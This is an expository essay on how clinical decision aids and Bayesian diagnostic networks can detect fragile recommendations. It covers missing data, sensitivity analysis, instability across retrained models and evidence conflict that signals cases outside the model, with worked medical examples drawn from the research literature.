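A wrong assumption about why data are missing can lead to extreme errors. *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, gives an example in which 1% of people have a disease and a test identifies them perfectly, but one person's result is missing. If results go missing at random, that person has a 99% chance of being healthy. If only positive results go missing, the person certainly has the disease, and if only negative results do, the person is certainly healthy. If half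 of the positive results and 1% of the negative results go missing, the chance of being healthy is 66%. Someone who knows nothing about why results go missing can therefore conclude only that this chance is between 0% and 100%.

In hospitals, a missing test result often means that a doctor saw no need for the test. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a 2025 plan for a model to predict blood clots, expects that its data will not be missing at random, because doctors are more likely to order a laboratory test if they suspect an abnormal result.

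Suppose that doctors skip the X-ray for 20% of patients whose lungs would show a shadow and 60% of patients whose lungs would be clear. The first patient's lack of an X-ray is then evidence that an X-ray would have been clear. The chance of a shadow drops from 65% to 38%, which lowers the chance of a bacterial infection from 70% to 58%. That is below the threshold, so the aid should no longer recommend antibiotics. The only new information is how doctors decide whom to X-ray.

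### Considering every possible value

De Cooman and Zaffalon proposed the conservative updating rule for aids whose designers don't know why data are missing. The rule fills in the blanks in every possible way, calculates the probability of each answer every time, and uses the lowest and highest results as that answer's lower and upper probabilities. The aid returns every answer that it cannot rule out. The first patient's chance of a bacterial infection ranges from 39% to 96%, so the aid returns both "antibiotics" and "no antibiotics". The fourth patient's chance ranges from 63% to 96%, so the aid recommends antibiotics.

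For a yes-or-no decision of this sort, the conservative rule gives a single recommendation exactly when the same-decision probability is 100%. The same-decision probability weights each combination of possible missing values by its probability under the model. The conservative rule uses no weights, because its result is valid whatever the reason the values are missing. Learning that reason later may shorten the aid's list of answers but will never add one.

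For that guarantee to hold, de Cooman and Zaffalon assume that once all the test values are known, the fact that some were missing gives no further information about the diagnosis. This assumption fails if a doctor skips an X-ray because the patient is too ill to move. How ill the patient is provides evidence about the infection that no X-ray result would fully replace, so the true probability could lie outside the range.

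### Learning from incomplete records

Data can also be missing from the records a system learns from. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) gives an example with ten people, five of them smokers. The task is to predict whether someone smokes from whether they have lung cancer and bronchitis. In the complete records, cancer is a strong sign of smoking and bronchitis a weak one. Zaffalon and Miranda then deleted six of the ten entries for bronchitis. The remaining four belong to two smokers without bronchitis and two non-smokers with it, so bronchitis now looks like a sign of not smoking.

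Two programs made predictions about new people whose cancer status was missing. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which learns the probabilities in a naive Bayes network from data. It ignored the missing values and predicted, with 90% confidence in each case, that a person with bronchitis was a non-smoker and that a person without it was a smoker. Both predictions were the opposite of what it had concluded from the complete records.

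The naive credal classifier instead considers every way of filling the blanks. In this example, there were 64 ways to complete the six deleted entries and two possible values for the new person's cancer status, and the program also tried a range of priors. The resulting classifiers disagreed, so the program returned both "smoker" and "non-smoker". A metarule based on ordinary confidence would have accepted the naive Bayes predictions, since their 90% confidence is above most thresholds.

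The credal classifier can give a definite answer even when some data are missing. When trained on the complete records, it did so for people whose cancer status was known but whose bronchitis status was missing. It abstained when only bronchitis status was known, because cancer was by far the better predictor.

Testing an aid on past cases may not reveal the problem. In another of Zaffalon and Miranda's examples, the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two features is present. In the past records, the second feature is left blank only when it is absent and the first is present, so the answer in these cases is always "yes". A classifier learns this pattern and gets 100% of such cases right in tests. But suppose that staff where the classifier is used leave the second feature blank only when both features are present. The right answer in these cases is now always "no", and the classifier's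 accuracy on them drops to 0%. The example is extreme, but Zaffalon and Miranda cite experiments on real data in which less extreme patterns also severely distorted measured accuracy.

### Does the cautious rule abstain too often?

Considering every possible value of the missing data can make an aid nearly useless. Take a patient with a fever, a raised white-cell count, a clear X-ray and no urine test. The chance of a bacterial infection is 40%, and the aid advises against antibiotics. Only 4% of such patients have the urine marker, but finding it would raise the chance of infection to 70%. The same-decision probability, the chance that the test would leave the advice unchanged, is 96%, yet the conservative rule abstains because one possible result would change the advice. In a hospital that rarely tests for the marker, the aid would abstain for every patient like this.

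Zaffalon and Miranda accept part of this objection, writing that the original rule's conclusions are "much too weak" if the designer knows that some values are missing at random. Their own rule lets the designer specify which variables have values missing at random. It handles those in the ordinary way and considers every possible value only for the others. If the hospital's reasons for ordering the urine test are unconnected with its result, this rule advises against antibiotics for the patient with the clear X-ray. It still abstains for the first patient, whose probability ranges from 40% to 86% depending on the X-ray.

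Their medical example shows the appeal and the weakness of the approach. A patient is short of breath but has no bronchitis. A junior doctor knows that the patient either smokes or has recently visited Asia, but not which. In the fictional network, tuberculosis is the likelier diagnosis if he has visited Asia (26%, compared with 5% for lung cancer), while lung cancer is likelier if he smokes (42%, compared with 4% for tuberculosis). The cautious rule therefore returns both diagnoses, and a senior doctor asks the patient, who turns out to have been to Asia.

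Under ordinary updating, the probability of cancer is 42% before the X-ray and would rise to 86% if the X-ray were abnormal. Given the patient's true history, the same abnormal X-ray makes tuberculosis 75% likely and cancer only 15% likely.

The patient in this story is very unusual, though. In the network, half of all people smoke and only 1% have been to Asia recently, so the ordinary method gives a probability of about 99% that he smokes. The method would be right about almost all such patients unless travelers were much more likely than smokers to give the unclear answer, and tuberculosis would become the more likely diagnosis only if they were more than 100 times as likely. By contrast, the recommendation for the first chest-infection patient reverses if doctors are about 2.4 times as likely to skip an X-ray that would be clear as one that would show a shadow. A difference of that size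 is easy to believe, so a warning is much better justified for the chest-infection patient.

Smets (1999) makes a similar point about another cautious method in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*. Ordinary probability is often the best approach when the usual assumptions about missing information are close to the truth, and the cautious method is useful mainly when those assumptions are wrong. An aid's designer can often find out whether they hold by asking the staff why they leave particular fields blank.

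### Clinical models with incomplete records

Many hospital prediction models calculate a patient's risk automatically as data enter the electronic record, and some inputs are often missing. *missForestPredict*, which presents a program for filling in missing values, mentions devices that fail to record or transmit a measurement. Doctors would often get no result from a model that required a complete record. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, list missing information as one reason doctors underuse these models. They propose adjusting the original model's coefficients to produce a smaller model that uses only the available inputs.

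The more common solution is to fill in the missing values. During development, statisticians usually recommend multiple imputation, which creates several copies of the data with different plausible values in the gaps. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, explains that this properly accounts for uncertainty about the missing values. But *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) points out that this method has to use the patient's outcome to fill the gaps, and nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its prediction. It cites earlier findings that developers should handle missing data the same way during development and in use.

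*Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, a comparison from November 2025, found that multiple imputation takes a lot of computing and may not be feasible in real time. Carrying the last measurement forward worked reasonably well for measurements that staff take often. Models that accept missing values directly, such as some based on decision trees, needed the least computing and also performed decently.

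Researchers have chosen different compromises. The blood-clot model will replace a missing number with the median for other patients and treat a missing category as "unknown", even though its developers expect the blanks to be informative. They plan to compare the results with those from multiple imputation. In *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, a 2025 study of bloodstream infections, the researchers filled gaps in the test data with models fitted to the training data. They left the outcome out of these models to mimic use at the bedside.

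Filling in a missing value can hide uncertainty that a metarule should report. The first patient's X-ray would most likely show a shadow. If a program entered "shadow" and the aid treated it as a real result, its estimate of the chance of a bacterial infection would rise from 70% to 86%. The doctor would see almost the same figure as for a patient who had had the X-ray. A model developed with the same filling method can correct for this on average, but the doctor still can't tell which patients have had the test.

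*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) notes that a model can make the best possible predictions without filling any gaps if it also receives a list of which values are missing. This works as long as the pattern of missing values stays the same. A model that has learned one hospital's testing habits may therefore fail at another, as in the example where accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The paper instead proposes training models to avoid relying on values that are likely to be missing.

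Each of these methods gives the doctor a number despite the gaps, and a developer could add a warning to most of them with little extra work. Where multiple imputation is feasible, for instance, the program already produces many plausible versions of the patient's record. It could run the model on each version and count how often the recommendation stays the same. For the first patient, about 66 of every 100 versions would still lead to antibiotics. That count estimates the same-decision probability, but the doctor doesn't see it if the program reports only the average.

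## How can an aid test whether its recommendation is fragile?

The second chest-infection patient has had every test, but the advice to give antibiotics depends on one doubtful table entry. A sensitivity analysis, the other check Lehner and colleagues suggested, can detect this. The aid changes an assumption and checks whether the recommendation stays the same.

### Finding the flipping point

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and doctors start treatment only if the probability of disease is above 50%. The designers are least sure of the false-positive rate, the share of healthy people who test positive. If that rate is x, the probability of disease after a positive test is

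> P(disease | positive) = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × x) = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9x)

The probability of disease falls to 50% when x reaches 10%, and the recommendation flips. If the designers estimate x at 8%, the probability is 56% and the recommendation is fragile, because an error of two percentage points would reverse it. If they estimate x at 2%, the probability is 83%, and the true rate would have to be five times their estimate to change the advice.

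Whether two points is a small error depends on where the estimate came from. If 8 of 100 healthy volunteers tested positive, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 4% to 15%, which includes the flipping point. If 800 of 10,000 did, the interval is 7.5% to 8.5%, and the same 56% is robust to errors in this number. A metarule could therefore read:

An aid can test whether its recommendation is fragile by varying each probability in its model, one at a time, across its plausible range. If changing any one of them reverses the recommendation, the aid should warn the user that the recommendation is fragile and name that probability.

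This is better than the earlier rule, which tested a two-point change in every entry. Two points is a large error in a rate the designers measured in 10,000 people, but a small one in a rate an expert guessed.

The same method works for larger networks. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, give the general rule: as one table entry x varies, any probability that the network calculates has the form

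> f(x) = (ax + b) ÷ (cx + d)

In the example, a is 0, b and d are 0.09, and c is 0.9. The rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability, which is the probability of the disease and the evidence together divided by the probability of the evidence. Each of these is a sum of products of table entries. No product contains x more than once, so each sum changes linearly with x. If the variable has more than two possible values, the other entries scale in proportion to keep the total at 100%.

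At most three constants determine the curve, so a program can find it with a few calculations and then solve for the point where the recommendation flips. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes how to find the constants for every entry in the network with one inward and one outward pass. This takes little enough computation that an aid could do it for each patient.

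### Do errors in the numbers usually matter?

A common criticism of Bayesian networks is that they need many probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, tested how much this matters by introducing errors into the probabilities in three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. The networks had 42, 146 and 245 variables and covered two, three and four diseases.

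The researchers converted each probability to the logarithm of its odds, added random noise and converted it back. At the lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, so an entry of 80% could easily become 98% or 29%. At the highest level, the typical factor was 1,000. They added noise separately to the chance that a disease causes a finding, the chance that a finding appears without any of the network's diseases, and the prevalence of each disease. They made ten noisy versions for each combination of network, noise level and type of probability. Including the three originals, they had 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times on simulated patients.

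Henrion and colleagues measured the average probability that a network assigned to the correct answer, whether a disease was present or absent. Noise lowered this average, especially noise in the links from diseases to findings, but surprisingly little for such large errors. They concluded that including the right diseases, findings and connections is much more important than having precise numbers.

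The loss was small partly because the evidence was often overwhelming. With all findings available, the original networks gave the truth an average probability of 97.8%. Noise barely changes probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Cutting the odds to a tenth lowers a probability of 99.9% only to 99%, but lowers 70% to 19%.

The other reason is the measure itself. Henrion and colleagues imagine patients who each have a 70% chance of a disease. Aid A always reports 70%. Aid B is noisy, reporting 100% for half the patients and 40% for the other half. The average probability that A gives to the truth is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, and B's is the same because its reports also average 70%. (The paper prints 0.56, apparently a slip in arithmetic.)

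A and B score equally but give very different advice. If doctors treat when the probability is above 50%, A recommends treatment for everyone and is right for 70% of patients, while B recommends it for a random half and is right for only 50%. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their measure can reward a noisy network for departing from the correct probability. But their own example contradicts their claim that if diagnosis is robust to imprecise numbers, decisions will be at least as robust.

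The average can also look good when a few cases are fragile. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the true disease from 55% to 45% for ten of 1,000 patients and doesn't affect the rest. The average probability drops by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the recommendation changes for all ten patients, and a metarule has to identify them.

### Fragile advice for individual patients

In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) analysed their network for estimating which of six stages an oesophageal cancer has reached. The network, built with two cancer specialists, has 42 variables and 932 probabilities. For each of 156 patients, they entered the patient's records and calculated how far each probability could move in either direction before the most likely stage changed. They called this distance the admissible deviation.

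For one patient, lowering a single probability from 5% to 4.8% changed the most likely stage of the tumour and might have changed the treatment. The probability was a kind of false-positive rate, the chance that a CT scan shows the tumour growing into the middle of the chest when it has not invaded any organ. No expert can estimate a probability precisely enough to tell 5% from 4.8%.

An aid could mislead users if it flagged advice whenever the calculated probability responded strongly to a small change in an entry, because a strong response does not mean that the advice is close to changing. In another patient, a one-point change in a 2% entry moved the probability of one stage by about two points, yet the entry could rise to 17% before the most likely stage changed. In a third, a one-point change moved no stage's probability by more than about a third of a point, but lowering the entry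 from 20% to 10% changed the most likely stage.

In the disease test, too, the recommendation is robust at the lower false-positive rate, even though the probability of disease is more sensitive there. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% lowers that probability by six points, from 83% to 77%. Raising it from 8% to 9% lowers the probability by only three points, from 56% to 53%.

Van der Gaag and Renooij thought their results contradicted the earlier findings of robustness, and suggested that sensitivity varies from one application to another. But both studies could be right because they measured different things. Large errors may do little harm on average while tiny ones reverse the answer for a particular patient. The entries that mattered also differed between patients, and for some patients as many as 826 of the 932 had an influence. The aid therefore has to repeat the analysis for each patient,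 because a single test cannot show that the network is robust.

### Changing several numbers at once

An analysis that varies one number at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. In the disease test example, the assumed false-positive rate is 8%. If that rate is actually 9%, the probability of disease is 53%. The probability is also 53% if the false-positive rate is 8% but only 9% of patients have the disease. Either change alone leaves the recommendation in place, but together they lower the probability to 49.7% and reverse it.

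Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give a more extreme example with two tests. Changing how often either test alone is positive has almost no effect on the probability of disease, but raising both rates together increases it steeply.

Checking every combination of entries soon becomes impractical. The oesophagus network has more than 430,000 pairs of entries, and far more groups of three. Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, showed that finding the smallest set of changes that would alter a result takes little more computation than analysing changes to a single number, if all the changes are in one table. It takes more if they are spread over several tables.

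Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli instead treat all the doubtful entries as uncertain at once. Their method calculates how much of the variation in the resulting probability comes from each entry, both alone and in combination with others. Designers can use this to decide which entries to measure better, and can safely hold an entry constant if it contributes almost nothing either way. But the probability may vary a lot without crossing the threshold that changes the recommendation. To decide whether to warn the user, an aid could draw all the doubtful entries at random from their plausible ranges many times and count how often the recommendation flips.

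### When the structure is wrong

No change to the numbers will reveal a missing disease or a missing connection. Suppose doctors repeat a less accurate test, which detects 90% of cases but has a false-positive rate of 20%. Both results are positive. An aid that treats the two results as independent calculates

> (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 69%

The advice to treat appears robust, because the false-positive rate of either test would have to rise from 20% to 45% to reverse it. But perhaps healthy people test positive because of a harmless substance in their blood, which is still there when they are tested again. If the repeat test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the probability of disease is only 33%. The aid mistakenly assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, and its table has no entry for a link between them.

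Designers can build a second model that includes the link missing from the first and compare the two recommendations, but they must first think of that alternative. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes the usual practice as trying a few alternative models that come to mind, and notes that formal analyses are rare. Different models often have no equivalent parameters, which makes their results hard to compare. This is less of a problem for a metarule, because it only has to compare recommendations.

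Henrion and colleagues generated their simulated patients from the same knowledge base as the networks, so their experiment could not test for a wrong structure. Their conclusion that structure matters more than precise numbers is therefore a reason to be cautious about any metarule that varies only the numbers.

### Retraining the model

To test whether a neural network's recommendation is fragile, designers train the network many times, on slightly different data or from different random starting values, and compare the recommendations for the same patient. They vary the training because the network has no table of false-positive rates to vary, and its thousands or millions of internal numbers mean little individually.

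Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend bootstrapping to test whether a recommendation is fragile. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats every step of building the model on that sample. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, which gives as many risk estimates for each new patient. The aid can then report how many estimates fall on each side of the treatment threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest that a split of 60% to 40% might be a reason to get more information before acting.

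Models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack illustrate the method. With the records of only 500 patients, one person's estimated risk was 24%, but the 95% interval ran from 8% to 58%. Estimates from a model based on 40,830 patients were far more stable.

Small samples are common in medical research. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* presents a model that uses brain scans to predict whether a drug will work for a hormone disorder. The researchers had 49 patients and retrained the model 1,000 times. On average, 26% of the retrained models classified a patient differently from the original model. For six patients, most of the retrained models did.

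Advice can stay the same even when the estimate behind it is unstable. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports that a child with an estimated risk of 20% might get anything from 10% to 30% from a retrained model. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so the child would stay in the high-risk group throughout that range. A metarule that warned about every wide range would flag this child unnecessarily.

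Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure these two effects separately. One measure is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's estimates across retrained models. The other, the decision flip rate, is the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about what to do. If 80 of 100 models recommend treatment and 20 don't, the flip rate is 32%.

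Each type of model was trained 100 times on simulated patients and tested on 10,000 others. The widths in this table are for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, just below the treatment threshold of about 53%.

| Model | Accuracy, 500 training cases | Width, 500 training cases | Width, 5,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 26 points | 8 points |
| Small neural network | 73.6% | 39 points | 13 points |
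| Larger neural network | 73.0% | 49 points | 15 points |

The three models were almost equally accurate, but the larger network's estimates for the same patient varied nearly twice as much as those from logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. A designer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the more stable model.

Some of this variation comes from randomness in training rather than from the patients in the training data. When Miller and Blume kept the 500 training cases fixed and changed only the random starting values and the order of training, the networks' estimates varied by 11 and 14 points. They describe this variation as comparable to the effect of new training data, but here it was less than a third as large.

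### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform equally well overall make conflicting predictions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied it in five kinds of medical image in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 neural networks in groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images with conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one group that classified blood cells to 50% for one that classified breast ultrasounds.

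"Equally valid" overstates how well some of these networks performed. In one ultrasound group, accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, but the test set had only 156 images, too few for the main statistical test to detect a difference. A second test, which compared the networks image by image, found more differences. In some groups, most networks did significantly worse than the best one, though every group had several that were not significantly worse.

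Disagreement between models can also reveal that one of them is bad despite a good overall score. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to predict blood clots in the leg veins of 6,087 patients. Three of the models, including a neural network and a logistic regression, had the same chance (84%) of ranking a random patient with a clot above a random patient without one. But if doctors had ruled out clots in patients with an estimated risk below 2%, they would have missed about 200 of the 1,146 clots using the neural network and about 20 using the logistic regression. About 5% of the patients the network put below 2% had a clot, so its estimates for them were too low. The third model put every patient above 2%, so it could not rule anyone out.

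If a metarule counts votes from these models, a disagreement could therefore reflect either a difficult patient or a badly calibrated model. Designers should first check that each model's probabilities are accurate near the threshold, because a disagreement indicates that the patient's recommendation is fragile only if they are.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a strict rule on their images, giving an answer only if every network in a set of two, five or ten agreed. The remaining answers were more often correct, but the rule left more images for a human expert. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier evidence that predictions vary most near the decision threshold and disproportionately for people from minority groups. If a hospital used such a rule, patients from these groups might get fewer answers from the aid.

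More data reduces some disagreements between models much more than others. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models at each of three sample sizes to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, and applied them to the same 100 patients. First they varied only the sample of training patients. Then they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour, the handling of missing data and the hospital (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö). The table shows the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for this diagnosis.

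| What varied | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 6% | 1% |
| Training sample, modelling choices, measurements and hospital | 12% | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, bootstrapping a single model would suggest that almost all its recommendations were robust, yet reasonable researchers who made different choices would still have disagreed about many patients. Part of the 11% comes from variants that predicted poorly. But all the models used the same six pieces of information about each patient, so the study left out one important source of disagreement. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from the records of 1,022 real patients.

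A model can improve results across a population even if many of its individual estimates are uncertain, so Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should abandon such models. Their results suggest that a metarule should rely on comparing a few models that differ in design and come from different hospitals, rather than on retraining one model hundreds of times.

Agreement among networks doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, networks trained from different starting values consistently gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images.

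## Can an aid recognise a case its model does not cover?

The patient with the blood clot has passed every check so far. He is an uncovered case, meaning one that breaks the assumptions used to build or train a system's model. The chest-infection aid's 86% is the probability that he has a bacterial infection, assuming he has one of the two infections in its model. None of the aid's calculations that rely on this assumption can provide evidence against it.

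In *Conflict and Surprise* (2013, first presented in 1991), Laskey calls the set of possibilities in a model its "small world". Laskey warns that a medical system may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is not in that world, and that a radar system whose model omits electronic interference may display "ghost targets". No designer can include every possibility, but a system that cannot repair its own model might still be able to warn the user that a case doesn't fit.

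### Evidence that does not fit together

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a warning sign that a Bayesian network can calculate from its own probabilities. If the model covers a case, the findings usually have a common cause and tend to occur together. Their joint probability should therefore be higher than if they were unrelated. The conflict measure compares the two:

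> conflict = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) × … ÷ P(x, y, …)]

Here x, y and so on are the findings. A positive value means that the network assigns them a lower probability of occurring together than they would have if they were unrelated. Each extra point doubles the ratio.

In their example, Sherlock Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes also set off. After several false alarms, he installs a seismometer at home and connects it to his office. Dr Watson later telephones to say that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows no vibration. It should show some if either a burglar walking around the house or an earthquake had set off the alarm. The conflict is 4.5, which means that the two findings would be about 23 times as likely to occur together if they were unrelated as they are under the model.

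Kjærulff (2005), in *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, prints the probabilities for a later version of the example. The alarm has a 55% chance of ringing, the seismometer has a 44% chance of showing no vibration, and the chance of both is 1.2%:

> log₂ (0.55 × 0.44 ÷ 0.012) = 4.3

The network's ordinary output does not show this. The output is a 38% probability of burglary, which looks like any other uncertain answer.

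An older measure, Habbema's surprise index from 1976, adds up the probabilities of all possible sets of findings that are no more likely than the observed one. For Holmes it is 3%, so only 3% of the cases the model covers should look at least this odd. Habbema suggested a threshold for suspicion between 1% and 10%. The index is easy to interpret, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of findings. The conflict measure uses probabilities the network produces anyway, so it adds almost nothing to the computing time.

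Jensen and colleagues tested their measure on part of MUNIN, a system for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases from electrical measurements. They asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a complete set of findings from a healthy thumb muscle. The conflict was 23.3, a ratio of about ten million to one. The total conflict is the sum of the conflicts within and between groups of findings, so they could trace most of it to one place in the network. Andreassen then realised that he had given them 200 microvolts for one measurement when the normal value was 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

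Another test combined findings from a healthy patient with the hypothesis of a muscle disease. A couple of the normal findings did not conflict with the disease, but the whole set did. A simpler check that compared findings two at a time could have missed the conflict.

### Wrong data, a missing cause or a rare one

Jensen and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a wrong value, like the one the muscle test exposed, from a case it does not cover. They imagine a system that monitors pregnancies through blood tests and contains only diseases relevant to pregnant women. If it receives a man's blood, the results may not fit together, but a laboratory error could produce the same pattern. A flag based on conflict should therefore prompt the user to recheck the data first, which is usually quick, and to suspect the model only if the data are right.

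MUNIN's designers had tried to account for cases the model did not cover by adding an "other" state to some of the variables. Such a state requires probabilities for each finding when the cause is "other", and nobody can estimate these well without knowing what the other cause is. For example, the designer of the chest-infection aid would have to guess how often patients with neither infection have a shadow on the X-ray. MUNIN's designers fed the network conflicting data and adjusted its probability tables until "other" became likely when it should. Jensen and colleagues also warn that adding these states can greatly increase the amount of computation.

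A conflict can also come from a rare cause that the model does include. Suppose Holmes's network includes floods, which have a probability of one in 1,000 and can set off the alarm without shaking the house. The conflict between the alarm and the seismometer is still 4.5 because floods are so rare. But a hypothesis H can explain a conflict away if the findings make it much more likely than before:

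> log₂ [P(H | findings) ÷ P(H)] > conflict

For the flood, Jensen and colleagues print 5.6 on the left-hand side, but the probabilities they state give a different value. Once Holmes sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood becomes 84%, which gives log₂ (0.84 ÷ 0.001) = 9.7. A value of 5.6 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, which would be plausible before he sees the rain. Both values exceed 4.5, so the flood explains the conflict with either one.

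A cause that explains the findings may still be unlikely. If the chance of a flood is 5%, Holmes should look out of the window to check, but he should not yet act as though his house were flooded. A useful flag would name the rare cause and suggest an observation that could confirm it. In Kjærulff's version, the probability of a flood is 0.6% before Holmes has any findings and 99% once he knows that the alarm has sounded, the seismometer shows no movement and it is raining heavily. The conflict measure for these three findings is slightly below zero.

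### The probability that the model has failed

Laskey put the problem in terms of probability. Let ε be the chance, before anyone sees the findings, that a case breaks the model's assumptions. Afterwards:

> odds of failure = [ε ÷ (1 − ε)] × [P(findings | assumptions fail) ÷ P(findings | assumptions hold)]

If ε is 1% and the findings are 1,000 times as likely when the assumptions fail as when they hold, the odds that the model has failed are 1/99 × 1,000, or about 10 to 1. The chance of failure rises from 1% to 91%.

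The same formula shows why the blood clot is so hard to detect. Fever, a raised white-cell count, a shadow and no urine marker is the most common of the aid's 16 possible combinations of findings, occurring in 19% of the patients it covers. Suppose one patient in 100 has a clot, and 19% of patients with clots also have this combination. The combination is then no evidence for or against a clot, so the chance of failure stays at 1%. If the aid also recorded whether the patient had a swollen leg, and swelling was 25 times as common with a clot as with an infection, its presence would raise the chance to 20%.

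To use the formula, a designer needs the probability of the findings when the assumptions fail, but calculating that would require a better model. Laskey's solution is a "straw" model, a crude substitute that nobody believes but that should fit the evidence better than the real model when the real one fails. The conflict measure, for example, uses a straw model that treats all the findings as unrelated.

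Laskey proved a limit on false alarms that holds for any straw model chosen in advance. If the real model's probabilities are right, the chance that a covered case scores above K is less than 2 to the power −K. Fewer than 4.5% of covered cases should therefore exceed Holmes's score of 4.5, and fewer than one in ten million should exceed the score of 23.3 from the muscle test. The theorem doesn't limit missed cases, because an uncovered case may score low.

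A small positive value is very weak evidence that the model does not cover a case. Jensen and colleagues treated any positive value as a sign of possible conflict, but Laskey constructed a model in which 55% of covered cases have a positive value. By the chest-infection aid's own table, 52% of the patients it covers have one too, though none can score above 0.71. The second patient, whose clear X-ray disagrees with his other findings, scores 0.38. The patient with the clot scores −0.48, because his findings fit together well as signs of a bacterial infection. A metarule that warned about every positive score would therefore flag about half of the patients the aid covers but would not flag the patient with the clot.

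A better straw model might help. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, a 1995 paper (Kim and Valtorta, 2013), describes a program that builds one automatically by keeping the network's diseases and findings but removing other variables, such as age and gender. To show why this is needed, the paper gives the example of someone applying a system for classifying geological resources to a moon rock.

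Their worked example is an invented network for breast and liver cancer that associates breast lumps with women and diabetes with men. For a patient with a lump, an abnormal X-ray and diabetes, the straw model of unrelated findings gives a score of −0.8, while the new one gives +0.5 and raises a warning. But the warning is weak, because Laskey's limit allows up to 70% of covered cases to score above 0.5, and this patient could be a rare case that the network handles correctly.

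### Conflict as a reason to revise assumptions

Marvin Cohen, who wrote the 1989 proposal with two co-authors, thought a system should do more with a conflict than report it. *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (Cohen, 2013; first presented in 1989) distinguishes two responses to conflicting evidence. One is to treat the disagreement as chance and combine the evidence statistically, and the other is to treat it as a symptom of a false belief and look for that belief.

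An earlier paper by Cohen (2013), written in the mid-1980s, shows how badly the statistical response can go wrong. Two analysts examine an object in an aerial photograph. The first is 99% sure that it is a field and gives a 1% chance that it is a forest. The second, relying on human informants, is 99% sure that it is a building and also gives a 1% chance that it is a forest. Because each has ruled out the other's preferred answer, combining their judgements with Dempster's rule makes it certain that the object is a forest.

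The usual remedy is to allow for some unreliability in each analyst. With a 1% doubt about the first analyst and a 2% doubt about the second, the belief in a field is 66%, in a building 32% and in a forest 1%. With doubts of 29% and 30%, field and building are almost level at 42% and 40%. The answer depends heavily on reliabilities that nobody has measured. The best evidence about them is the analysts' disagreement, but under belief-function theory the designer must judge reliability without using the analysts' reports.

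Cohen's program, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, records the assumptions behind each conclusion. When a conflict is strong enough, the program searches for an assumption that matters to the conclusion but has little evidence behind it, revises it, and combines the evidence again. It does not revise a well-supported assumption because of a weak conflict.

Revising assumptions after the fact can also protect a mistake. In one of Cohen's examples, an intelligence analyst is 90% sure that an enemy will attack and expects to see artillery moving forward, but none appears. The analyst had judged that seeing no artillery was 20% likely if an attack was coming and 80% likely if not, so the probability of an attack should fall to 69%. But the analyst may now decide that the artillery could be hidden, change those figures to 40% and 60%, and reinterpret the earlier evidence to raise the starting probability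 to 99%. The probability of an attack then stays at about 99%. Both sets of numbers obey the rules of probability. Cohen used the example to defend people accused of clinging to their beliefs, but someone determined to explain away a warning could revise their assumptions in the same way.

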